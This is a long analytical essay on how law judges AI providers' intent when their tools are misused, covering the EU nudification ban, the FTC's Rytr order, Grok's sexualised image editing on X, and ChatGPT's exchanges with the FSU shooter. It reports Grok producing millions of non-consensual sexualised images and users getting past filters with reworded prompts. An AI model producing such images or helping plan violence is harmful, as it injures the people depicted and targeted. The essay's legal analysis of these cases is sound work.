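The European Union has made intent less important. In July 2026 it amended its AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

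Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider may not put such a system on the market in either of two cases:

- Generating the material is "the intended purpose of the AI system".
- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

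So the ban applies if the purpose is to generate the material, or if the system lacks safeguards and that outcome was foreseeable. Professional users break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of generating the material.

Even the first case requires little guesswork about what anyone was thinking. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A slogan about undressing anyone therefore largely determines what the system is for in the EU, whereas in an American court it is evidence from which a jury may infer what the owner wanted. A careful owner could advertise a "fashion editor" without mentioning nudity, but he would then have to satisfy the second test.

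A general assistant with an image function, such as Grok, would normally fall under the second test as well. A provider can fail this test even if it sincerely dislikes what its users do. The regulation's explanatory text lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and acting on reports of abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also account for users who try to get around them. A provider whose filter fails whenever someone rephrases a request would probably fail the test, but one whose model produces nudes only after substantial retraining might not.

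The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch (2026) had argued in April that providers who take appropriate precautions, and whose systems don't explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes, should not be liable when other people misuse those systems or bypass their protections. The final text partly matches this position. It requires only reasonable measures and takes into account how the provider released the system, since the maker of an open-source model can't correct copies already downloaded. But providers still have to respond to misuse they never wanted.

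The ban does not make every system for generating nudes illegal. If a system is meant for making realistic nudes of identifiable people, its safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. A site for consenting performers could therefore stay open if it checked for their consent. The ban on intimate material also does not cover pictures that show no intimate parts, such as the free bikini pictures some of the San Francisco defendants offered, though it would cover the paid version.

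Nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will apply words such as "adequate" and "reliably". The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Britain's approach to the tool itself

Britain also has new offences of making or supplying nudification tools, and the Home Office issued guidance on them for police in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

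The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed a separate offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create child abuse images. This comes close to defining the crime by the tool's design. Prosecutors would have to prove what the tool was made for, and could do so from the images used to train it or the instructions that came with it.

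The wording resembles the EU's first test but has no equivalent of the second. Someone who retrains an ordinary image model on abuse images has adapted it to produce such images. A company whose general-purpose model can produce them because its filters are poor has made a dangerous product, but has not obviously made or adapted it for that use. Under the EU rule, the same company could be fined without proof that it built the model for abuse.

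A law can reasonably criminalize mere possession of such a tool only when there is almost no innocent reason to have one. This is clearly true of tools for making child abuse images, apart from uses such as police work and safety testing.

### Rytr's review writer

Rytr, a company in Delaware, sells a suite of AI writing tools to subscribers. One function drafted reviews of products and services. In September 2024 the FTC published a complaint against the company as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of AI cases.

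The agency argued that Rytr gave its customers the means to deceive the public. It also argued that offering a tool that could produce many reviews without regard for their accuracy was an unfair practice, meaning one likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Neither theory required proof that Rytr wanted fake reviews.

The FTC alleged in its complaint that Rytr's service produced "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort" and had little or no legitimate use. It also cited Rytr's own records, which showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled without a trial and accepted an order that banned it from offering any service dedicated to, or advertised as, generating reviews. The commissioners approved the order in December 2024 over the dissents of Andrew Ferguson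 and Melissa Holyoak.

Those heavy users are the strongest part of the case. Few people buy a thousand products in a year and want to review them all, so an account that generates thousands of reviews probably doesn't belong to an ordinary shopper. Dr Tate's morphine orders were suspicious for the same reason.

But this evidence is about particular customers and may not describe the rest. Suppose that 1,000 people each draft five honest reviews while one user generates 5,000. Half of the reviews then come from one suspicious account, although 99.9 percent of the users are honest. The FTC would also have needed figures for the light users to support the claim that the tool had almost no legitimate use.

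The records also don't show what Rytr knew. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned Direct Sales about its customers, but the FTC did not allege that anyone at Rytr had known, or should have known, that heavy users were breaking the law or even publishing the reviews they generated. A heavy user might be a marketing agency that generates fifty versions of a text and uses none of them.

### Why the FTC reversed itself

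Ferguson argued in his dissent that the majority's theory would condemn anyone who makes pencils, printers, smartphones or any other tool that somebody might use to make a false advertisement. By December 2025 he was the FTC's chairman, and on 22 December the agency set the order aside, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives a legal reason and a political one. The legal reason is that, in the agency's revised view, its complaint had not described a violation. A company can be responsible for giving others the means to deceive if it supplies them with deceptive marketing material, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The agency found that none of these applied. A product with a legitimate use is not inherently deceptive,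 and the agency had acknowledged in the complaint that an honest customer might want an editable first draft. The unfairness theory also failed, because the complaint showed neither a likely injury to consumers nor a reason to think that harm outweighed the benefits.

The reversal had a political reason. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The Rytr reversal was the first result. The commissioners named on the new order were Ferguson and Mark Meador, and Rytr had agreed to it, so nobody involved had much reason to defend the original order. No court has ruled on either of the FTC's positions.

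The change of personnel doesn't make the new reasoning wrong. The point about unpublished reviews is strong, because a fake review misleads nobody until someone posts it. The agency's treatment of benefits is less convincing. It cited the complaint's phrase about genuine-sounding reviews as though the phrase contradicted the claim that the tool had little legitimate use. But sounding genuine is just what someone who has never tried the product would want from a review, and the earlier commissioners surely meant the phrase as an accusation.

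The comparison with pencils also goes too far. Rytr could make up the customer's experience, which a pencil leaves to the writer. If the tool had asked users what they liked and disliked and then tidied up their answers, it would have been much closer to a pencil. A tool that needs almost no information from its user is relatively more useful to someone with no experience to report, though it is still useful to the many honest people who dislike writing.

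The law firm Fox Rothschild, in *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026), interprets the decision as a shift from pursuing tools that could produce fake reviews to pursuing the people who publish them. The FTC also sent companies a letter about its rule against fake reviews. A business that buys a thousand five-star reviews and posts them can hardly claim an innocent purpose, so a case against it is easier to prove than one against the toolmaker, at least when the FTC can find the business.

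### When a narrow function is enough

Both functions were narrow, and the output alone doesn't show whether either was used lawfully. You can't tell from a fake nude whether the woman agreed to it, or from a review of a blender whether its author owns the blender. The functions differ in who is likely to want them. Most people in a nudification site's pictures probably didn't agree to them, because those who do agree have easier ways to get a picture, whereas plenty of people who want help with a review have bought the product.

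A narrow function is therefore strong evidence of purpose only if it has almost no lawful demand and its makers chose to offer it anyway. Selling morphine to a small-town doctor in lots of 5,000 tablets comes close to meeting this test, and offering to nudify photos of strangers comes closer. If many honest people want the function, it shows only that misuse is possible, as with sugar, even if an investigator can easily find people misusing it.

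An accuser can also make almost any feature look narrow by describing it narrowly. "Writing" is a broad use, "reviews" is narrower, and "reviews by people who never bought the product" leaves no lawful use. The last description assumes what the accuser has to prove. It is safer to describe a feature as its makers presented it to customers. Rytr offered a function for reviews, so "reviews" is a fair description. The owners of the nudification sites offered to undress anyone, so a fair description of their product is itself incriminating.

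Different marketing or safeguards could have reversed the two cases. If Rytr had advertised five-star reviews of products its customers had never tried, the same software would have been good evidence that it wanted fake reviews. A site using the same image model as Undressai.com would be much harder to accuse if it matched each uploaded photograph to a live picture of a consenting adult.

Without such a slogan, the next best evidence of intent is that the provider rejected a safeguard honest customers would hardly notice. Rytr could have limited each account to, say, fifty reviews a month. If its managers had considered a limit and refused it because the heaviest users paid well, their position would have been close to that of Direct Sales, which offered discounts on morphine, but the FTC alleged no such refusal.

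## Grok's image editing and the French criminal investigation

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a general-purpose assistant that answers questions, writes text and makes pictures. Around New Year 2026, very large numbers of people on X, the social network that xAI owned, used it to make the kind of images the nudification sites had offered. French prosecutors want judges to place Musk and his companies under formal investigation, and American plaintiffs accuse xAI of choosing weak safeguards to attract users. No court has decided whether the prosecutors or the plaintiffs are right.

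### From Spicy mode to editing on X

xAI had already had trouble with pictures of real people. On 9 December 2024 it launched an image model called Aurora, then withdrew it within hours because it made photorealistic images of them without safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Musk fails to appear before Paris prosecutors* (2026).

On 4 August 2025 the company launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" mode for sexually explicit material. The next day a reporter from The Verge documented that it had made topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity, according to *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), the city's complaint against Musk's companies. Ten days later fifteen groups asked authorities to investigate. At that time the feature was in a separate app, which made it somewhat harder to use real photographs, according to the Consumer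 Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).

On 20 December 2025 Musk announced that Grok could edit images directly on X. Anyone could now press a button on a stranger's post, or tag Grok's account in a reply, and ask Grok to change the photograph. When people tagged the account, it posted the result publicly.

Users were already asking Grok to put women in bikinis when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, with the comment "Perfect". Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

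The company then restricted the feature twice. On 8 January it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying users, who could still use them to undress people in images. On 14 January it said it had stopped Grok's account on X from putting real people in revealing clothing. After that, Grok mostly ignored requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Neither change applied to the separate Grok app and website.

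NBC News still got sexualised images from Grok in February. In March the Dutch organisation Offlimits made a sexualised video of a real person from one photograph, and a court in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop generating non-consensual nudes in the Netherlands or pay €100,000 a day.

### Counting the images

According to the most widely quoted estimate, from the British nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

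CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then applied that share to the total. The sample is large enough to make the 65 percent fairly precise. The figure for children is based on only 101 pictures, so with sampling error the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if CCDH judged every age correctly.

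An image counted as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The definition applied whether or not the person was real or had consented, so Musk's picture of himself would count. The number of non-consensual images of real people is therefore lower than 3 million, though nobody knows by how much.

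Other researchers counted different things:

- Conger and colleagues used AI models to examine 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41 percent of the 4.4 million images posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.
- Bouchaud (2025), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, found people in minimal attire in 53 percent of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January.
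- The researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot. Her analysis covered a single day.
- Copyleaks, an AI detection company, identified about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, as Indicator reports.

These figures are easy to mix up. The Next Web applied the newspaper's 41 percent to CCDH's 4.6 million images. Baltimore says in its complaint that Grok made CCDH's 3 million images in the eleven days after Musk's post, but CCDH's period began two days before the post.

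Even the lowest of the three estimates covering a week or more, 41 percent, makes sexualised pictures one of the main uses of the feature. Megaupload's managers had to look through users' accounts to learn what people were sharing, whereas xAI's own account was publishing these pictures. But the figures describe what users did once the feature was open, which xAI may not have expected.

### The Paris investigation

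The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office began investigating X in January 2025 over complaints that its algorithms were biased. The case later expanded to include Grok posts that allegedly denied the Holocaust. On 2 January 2026 two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, reported the sexual deepfakes, and prosecutors added them to the case, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. The deepfake offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine.

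*Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (Indonesia Tribune, 2026) reports that French police searched X's Paris office on 3 February with Europol, the EU's police agency. Musk called the search a "political attack". Prosecutors summoned him and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither attended. French law sets no penalty for missing a voluntary interview, so their absence is evidence of very little.

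*French prosecutors summon Elon Musk* (Petrequin, 2026) reports that the suspected offences include complicity in possessing and spreading pornographic images of minors. Under French law, an accomplice must have knowingly helped with the offence but need not have wanted it for its own sake. The case may therefore depend on who knew what and when. Yaccarino left X in July 2025, before Grok Imagine existed, so prosecutors more likely summoned her over the older parts of the investigation than over the image editing.

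On 7 May the prosecutor's office opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. It asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings Corp under formal investigation, a step that comes before any decision about a trial. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that if any of the five ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant with the same effect. Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Johanna Brousse, the head of the cybercrime section, was calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, so the judges had apparently not done so by late August.

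### Was the scandal planned?

In March the Paris prosecutors told the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that the controversy over Grok's deepfakes "may have been deliberately orchestrated to artificially boost the value" of X and xAI. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had announced in February that it was acquiring xAI, and the combined company planned to sell shares to the public in June.

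xAI and X had a possible motive for planning a scandal. Before the merger, xAI had lost $1.46 billion in a quarter on revenue of $107 million, and the prosecutors thought X was "clearly losing momentum". On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history. But most companies about to sell shares want attention, so the motive is weak evidence that the scandal was planned.

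A scandal of this kind is also an odd way to try to raise a share price. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok within two weeks, and several governments opened investigations. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* reports that SpaceX later had to warn investors that Spicy mode could expose it to regulatory and reputational risks. It seems more likely that xAI wanted a popular feature and was slow to give up the traffic. The engagement figures fit both explanations, but messages from before 31 December about how to time or provoke the controversy could support the prosecutors' theory.

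The US Justice Department refused to help the French investigators in April. In a letter, the department accused them of using criminal law "to regulate a public square for the free expression of ideas" and called their requests an effort to entangle the United States in a politically charged case. The Paris office answered that the French constitution guarantees judicial independence. Musk welcomed the refusal and wrote, "This needs to stop."

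French investigators can study the images that Grok posted, but intent could be harder to prove, because xAI is based in California and most messages about why it released the image editing feature are probably there too. The European Commission, which opened its own investigation of X in late January, ordered X and xAI to preserve their internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

### What American plaintiffs allege

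Plaintiffs filed the first class action in a federal court in California on 23 January. They allege that xAI knew the danger to women and girls but "has chosen instead to capitalize on" the demand for humiliating images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Baltimore sued in March, and three Tennessee teenagers brought another class action. In August, another suit alleged that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images it produces, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

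Oregon and Virginia filed the first state lawsuits on 23 November. Virginia's complaint makes the most direct accusation of intent, alleging that Musk and his colleagues "saw a market opportunity for more profits", removed industry-standard safeguards and promoted Spicy mode as a way to make nudes. The state says weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", as quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

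But both states sued under consumer protection laws, and much of their case concerns what the companies told the public, such as X's statement that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. If the states prove that such assurances misled consumers, they may win on that point even if nobody at xAI wanted the images. The claim resembles the fraud allegation about Megaupload's Abuse Tool, in which the false assurance mattered more than the software.

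Baltimore's complaint makes a similar claim, but part of its evidence is weak. It says the companies' own marketing promised that Spicy mode "does not support uploading photos of real people", but the quotation comes from grok-imagine.art, which is apparently not an xAI site.

SpaceX's AI subsidiary, which now runs Grok, told the states that people had made the images by violating its terms and "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had acted promptly and that its software now screens every prompt and finished image (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

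This is more plausible for the months after 14 January, when users traded tricks such as asking for "artistic nudity", than for the first two weeks. Someone who replied to a photograph with a request to put the woman in a bikini was not circumventing anything. The company has also tried to hold users responsible in court. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that xAI sued one in July over abuse images made with Grok. The user may well be guilty, but Grok still generated the images.

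xAI has lost some procedural arguments. On 30 July a judge let the women in the California case remain anonymous because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, as reported by Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September a judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling decided what xAI intended, or whether US immunity for user content covers pictures made by a company's own model.

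In another case, the company challenged a Minnesota law against sexually explicit deepfakes, and Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September to block the law, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). The challenge is weak evidence that the company wants deepfakes, since a company can object to a ban because it is expensive to follow or restricts lawful speech.

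### An explicit mode for adults

Spicy mode shows that xAI wanted people to make sexual content. Many adults want such content, and it is generally legal if the people in it are fictional adults. Oregon alleges that the mode was part of an effort to distinguish Grok from its competitors. xAI could admit that without admitting anything unlawful, because offering a lawful product that rivals avoid is ordinary competition.

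The mode is harder to defend when it undresses real people. A company that wanted only the lawful business could have excluded photographs of real people from the mode, and few honest customers would have minded. Poor testing could at first have explained the Taylor Swift videos, but after The Verge published its findings, xAI could no longer plausibly claim that it didn't know of the problem.

But Spicy mode had existed for more than four months before the flood began. In December xAI separately decided to let people edit one another's pictures in public. That feature has many lawful uses, such as removing a passer-by from a holiday photograph, so the existence of Spicy mode does not show why xAI released the editing feature.

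### Weak filters

Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate testing before release, filters for prompts and outputs, outside evaluations, and monitoring of users' workarounds. If other providers had these safeguards, xAI cannot easily argue that they were technically impossible. But a company may leave them out because it is in a hurry or dislikes restrictions in general. Baltimore's complaint cites a comparison in which Grok was the most permissive language model tested. That result fits a general dislike of filters better than a specific desire for deepfakes.

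Proof that xAI "stripped out" safeguards, as Virginia claims, would be stronger evidence of intent than a failure to build them. If the company had a working filter for real people and removed it before opening the feature on X, someone decided to remove it and probably recorded why. The friction in the earlier app suggests that such evidence may exist.

The states also cite safety instructions that called for presuming good faith and noted that "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean a minor, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Wired report. The guidance on "girl" has an innocent explanation, because people often call adult women girls, and blocking the word would mean refusing many lawful requests. "Teenage" is much harder to excuse, as most teenagers are minors. Wrongly refusing a picture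 of a nineteen-year-old also does far less harm than making a sexual picture of a fifteen-year-old. Whoever wrote the instruction evidently considered the ambiguity and accepted the risk, which looks like recklessness but doesn't prove that the writer wanted pictures of children.

Oregon also relies on reports to the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for suspected child exploitation. Reports from xAI and X Corp rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The increase may reflect more abuse, better detection or both, and X Corp's reports may have nothing to do with Grok. It would also be unfair to treat reporting as a sign of guilt. The quality of xAI's reports is more troubling, because fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 it had submitted since 2025 were initially actionable. The rest lacked information that investigators needed. Carelessness could explain this, but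 xAI's response to any complaints about the missing information would be better evidence of its attitude.

### Musk's bikini picture

Musk's post of himself in a bikini is the closest thing in the public record to encouragement. He was entitled to edit his own image, but the post also showed tens of millions of followers that Grok would edit a photograph of a real person this way, and that he approved of the result. The studios suing MiniMax make a similar argument about its Spider-Man advertisements.

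Grok posted about fourteen times as many images in the nine days from Musk's post as in the nine days before. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, because the trend was already spreading. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk at first laughed at the undressed images and praised X's user growth.

The post is good evidence that he knew about the trend and wanted people to use the feature. Whether it also shows that he wanted them to use it on people who had not agreed depends on what he had seen by then. A joke about himself on 31 December is ambiguous, but encouraging more edits after seeing women's complaints would be much less ambiguous.

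### Two weeks in January

A slow response can show that a provider wanted misuse to continue, but the delay only counts from when the provider learned of the problem and has to be compared with how quickly the provider could have acted.

Baltimore cites a 1 January post in which Grok's account acknowledged "isolated cases" of images showing minors in minimal clothing, and treats it as an admission by the companies. But the post ends with a count of its own characters, which suggests the chatbot wrote it, and a chatbot can generate an apology without anyone at the company knowing about the problem. Musk's participation and Bier's post about record traffic are better evidence of what people at the company knew, since someone watching a record surge would normally find out what was causing it.

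xAI took two weeks from Musk's post to announce a block on X. That was faster than Megaupload, which allegedly kept paying the uploader VV despite 85 notices over four years. But xAI had withdrawn Aurora within hours, so it could evidently have acted sooner. At CCDH's average rate, each day of delay added about 270,000 sexualised images, roughly 2,100 of them appearing to show children.

xAI could have switched off image editing for everyone while its engineers built a filter. Honest users would have temporarily lost a feature they had only just received. For a day or two, managers might reasonably have hoped that a narrower fix was nearly ready, but this explanation gets worse with each day that passes. The delay is strong evidence that they accepted the abuse for a time. It is much weaker evidence that they wanted it, because managers who were simply reluctant to lose record traffic would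 have acted the same way.

The block of 14 January doesn't settle the question of intent either. Two countries had already cut off access to Grok, so even a company that approved of the images had good reason to stop them on X.

Oregon alleges that nearly 30 percent of the sexualised images of children that CCDH had identified were still publicly accessible on X a week or more later. That is only about 30 of the 101 images, too few for the company to blame volume for its failure to remove them if it had received specific notice. If it had not, the failure shows only that its own searches missed them.

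### Charging for the feature

From about 8 January, Grok's account told non-paying users that they could "subscribe to unlock these features" and gave them a link. Baltimore alleges that the company turned a widely abused feature into a premium product. The nudification sites in San Francisco also charged users, but mostly for the nudity itself, whereas X charged for all of Grok's image tools, including for harmless uses such as making a birthday card.

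Conger and colleagues found that the restriction also reduced the number of images significantly. A company can put a feature behind a paywall faster than it can build a reliable filter, and it can identify paying customers more easily if they break the law. But according to Futurism, Grok's website continued to undress people for free, so the paywall was a poor safeguard and would also have been a poor way to make money from undressing people.

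A company looking for a quick fix would therefore have been about as likely to introduce the paywall as one looking for a profit. The paywall does show that by 8 January xAI considered the problem serious enough to restrict a very popular feature, but the company let paying customers keep using it for another six days. Sales records and internal messages could show why. If managers saw that people were subscribing to undress others in images, and delayed the block to keep that revenue, they would have had the same kind of stake in the misuse as Gross had in his customers' illegal distilling.

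## OpenAI and the Florida State University shooting: a provider that holds the conversation

The pictures that Grok edited on X were public, so outsiders could count them. Chatbot conversations are usually private, but the provider normally stores them, and a user may have typed out a plan. On 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a shooting at Florida State University (FSU) a year earlier. OpenAI also faces lawsuits over a shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. Its staff had reportedly worried about the killer months before that shooting.

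### The messages before the FSU shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people on the university's Tallahassee campus and wounded five or six others (accounts differ). Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder. The evidence in his case includes more than 200 AI messages, according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*.

After prosecutors reviewed the chat logs, Uthmeier said Ikner had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when the most people would be on campus. In the hours and minutes before the attack, Ikner also asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to get media attention, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

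Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued OpenAI in May. Rinkerman (2026) summarises her complaint in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns from photographs, explained how to use them, and answered the question about media attention with rough numbers. She argues that months of such conversations would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was about to hurt people.

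OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given "factual responses" that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). The company also said it had contacted the police after the shooting to share information about the account.

Most of the reported questions have innocent versions. Many students want to know when a building is busy, and many gun owners ask about ammunition. Taken separately, the answers are more like sugar than morphine. But the same person asked ChatGPT about guns, crowds, punishment and victims, and OpenAI's defence doesn't really address that combination.

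### If ChatGPT were a person

Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that someone then commits or attempts may count as a principal, as responsible as the person who carried it out. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), Uthmeier applied this rule to the chat logs and said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

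This comparison leaves out the hardest part of the case, which is that prosecutors would have to find a guilty mind somewhere in OpenAI. A person who answered all those questions might well be guilty, because they would probably have understood what Ikner was planning and helped him anyway. Uthmeier assumes that guilty mind by imagining a person in ChatGPT's place. Joshi's own complaint suggests how difficult it could be to find one in OpenAI, because she alleges that the system either failed to recognise the threat or was not designed to, which implies that it alerted nobody.

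Uthmeier admitted that he did not know whether OpenAI was criminally liable. He said prosecutors have long charged corporations with crimes, but called AI "uncharted territory", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. He told reporters that his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". The last phrase describes negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, which is often enough for a civil claim. But aiding and abetting requires an intention to help.

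The subpoenas demanded:

- OpenAI's policies and internal training materials, from March 2024 to April 2026, on users who threaten to harm others or themselves
- its policies on cooperating with the police and reporting possible past, present or future crimes, with the dates of any changes
- organisation charts for three dates, the last of them the day of the shooting, and lists of the employees working on ChatGPT
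- everything the company had published about the shooting.

Uthmeier said he would use these policies and training materials to decide on corporate liability, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). The documents could show that OpenAI expected some users to plan violence and had decided how to respond. Any careful provider would have such documents, though, and a provider without them would look worse. A policy becomes evidence of intent only if it requires staff to tolerate something they would otherwise have stopped, such as dangerous behavior by paying customers.

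The published list does not include emails, chats, or records of whether OpenAI's systems had flagged Ikner. Those would be the best evidence of what anybody knew about him. The organisation charts may be a first step, since prosecutors need to know who was in charge before they can ask for those people's messages.

### Florida's civil suit and its proposed new crime

On 1 June the Florida Attorney General's Office also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Its announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of "knowingly" releasing a dangerous product. Its *Complaint* (2026) also uses the language of criminal law, alleging that "mass shooters have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages". But in the same sentence the office blames OpenAI's misrepresentations and its "careless" introduction of ChatGPT,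 and carelessness is not enough for aiding and abetting.

None of the suit's ten counts requires Florida to prove that OpenAI wanted a shooting. Four are for unfair or deceptive trade practices, two for negligence and gross negligence, two for a defective product and missing warnings, one for fraudulent misrepresentation and one for public nuisance. Even the fraud count concerns what OpenAI knew about the truth of its safety claims.

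An earlier Florida case shows why plaintiffs may not need more. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let a mother sue Character Technologies, whose chatbots imitate fictional characters, over her teenage son's suicide. Conway treated the app as a product, at least for claims about defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also let the mother claim that Google had aided and abetted the company, because the allegations, if true, suggested that Google knew the company was distributing a defective product.

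That kind of knowledge is much broader than knowing about one dangerous user. A plaintiff could prove it with general safety warnings, even if nobody at the company had heard of the user. The parties settled in January 2026, before the claims reached trial. In the FSU cases, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses facts to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

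In September Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. The penalties could apply to any business with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). A deployer that builds its own product on OpenAI's model and adjusts the safety settings might therefore be liable too. Uthmeier's office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend, so Florida might hold companies criminally liable for a chatbot's conduct without proof of a guilty mind.

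The proposal suggests that the attorney general doubts whether current law covers OpenAI's conduct. If a provider were already a principal to any crime its chatbot helped with, prosecutors would have little need for a new offence. This is weak evidence, though, because legislatures often pass specific laws against things that are already illegal, and the proposed law would add penalties designed for companies, such as a court-ordered monitor or a suspension of business in the state. Uthmeier was also campaigning for election in November.

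The criminal investigation was still under way when Florida's attorney general made the proposal. Legislators would not consider it before March without a special session, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Later in September, he asked the judge in the civil case to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

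### What OpenAI's staff knew about Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at a school before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*).

She had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. OpenAI told Canadian authorities that it had banned her months before the shooting but that she had evaded detection and opened another account, according to NPR. A Wall Street Journal report summarised by NPR says that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her posts and that employees were alarmed enough to consider alerting the police, but the company decided not to. OpenAI has since said that it is strengthening its procedure for referring accounts to the police.

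Survivors and victims' families have filed dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI. Survivors allege that the company knew the shooter was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, rejected recommendations to call the police. OpenAI denies this.

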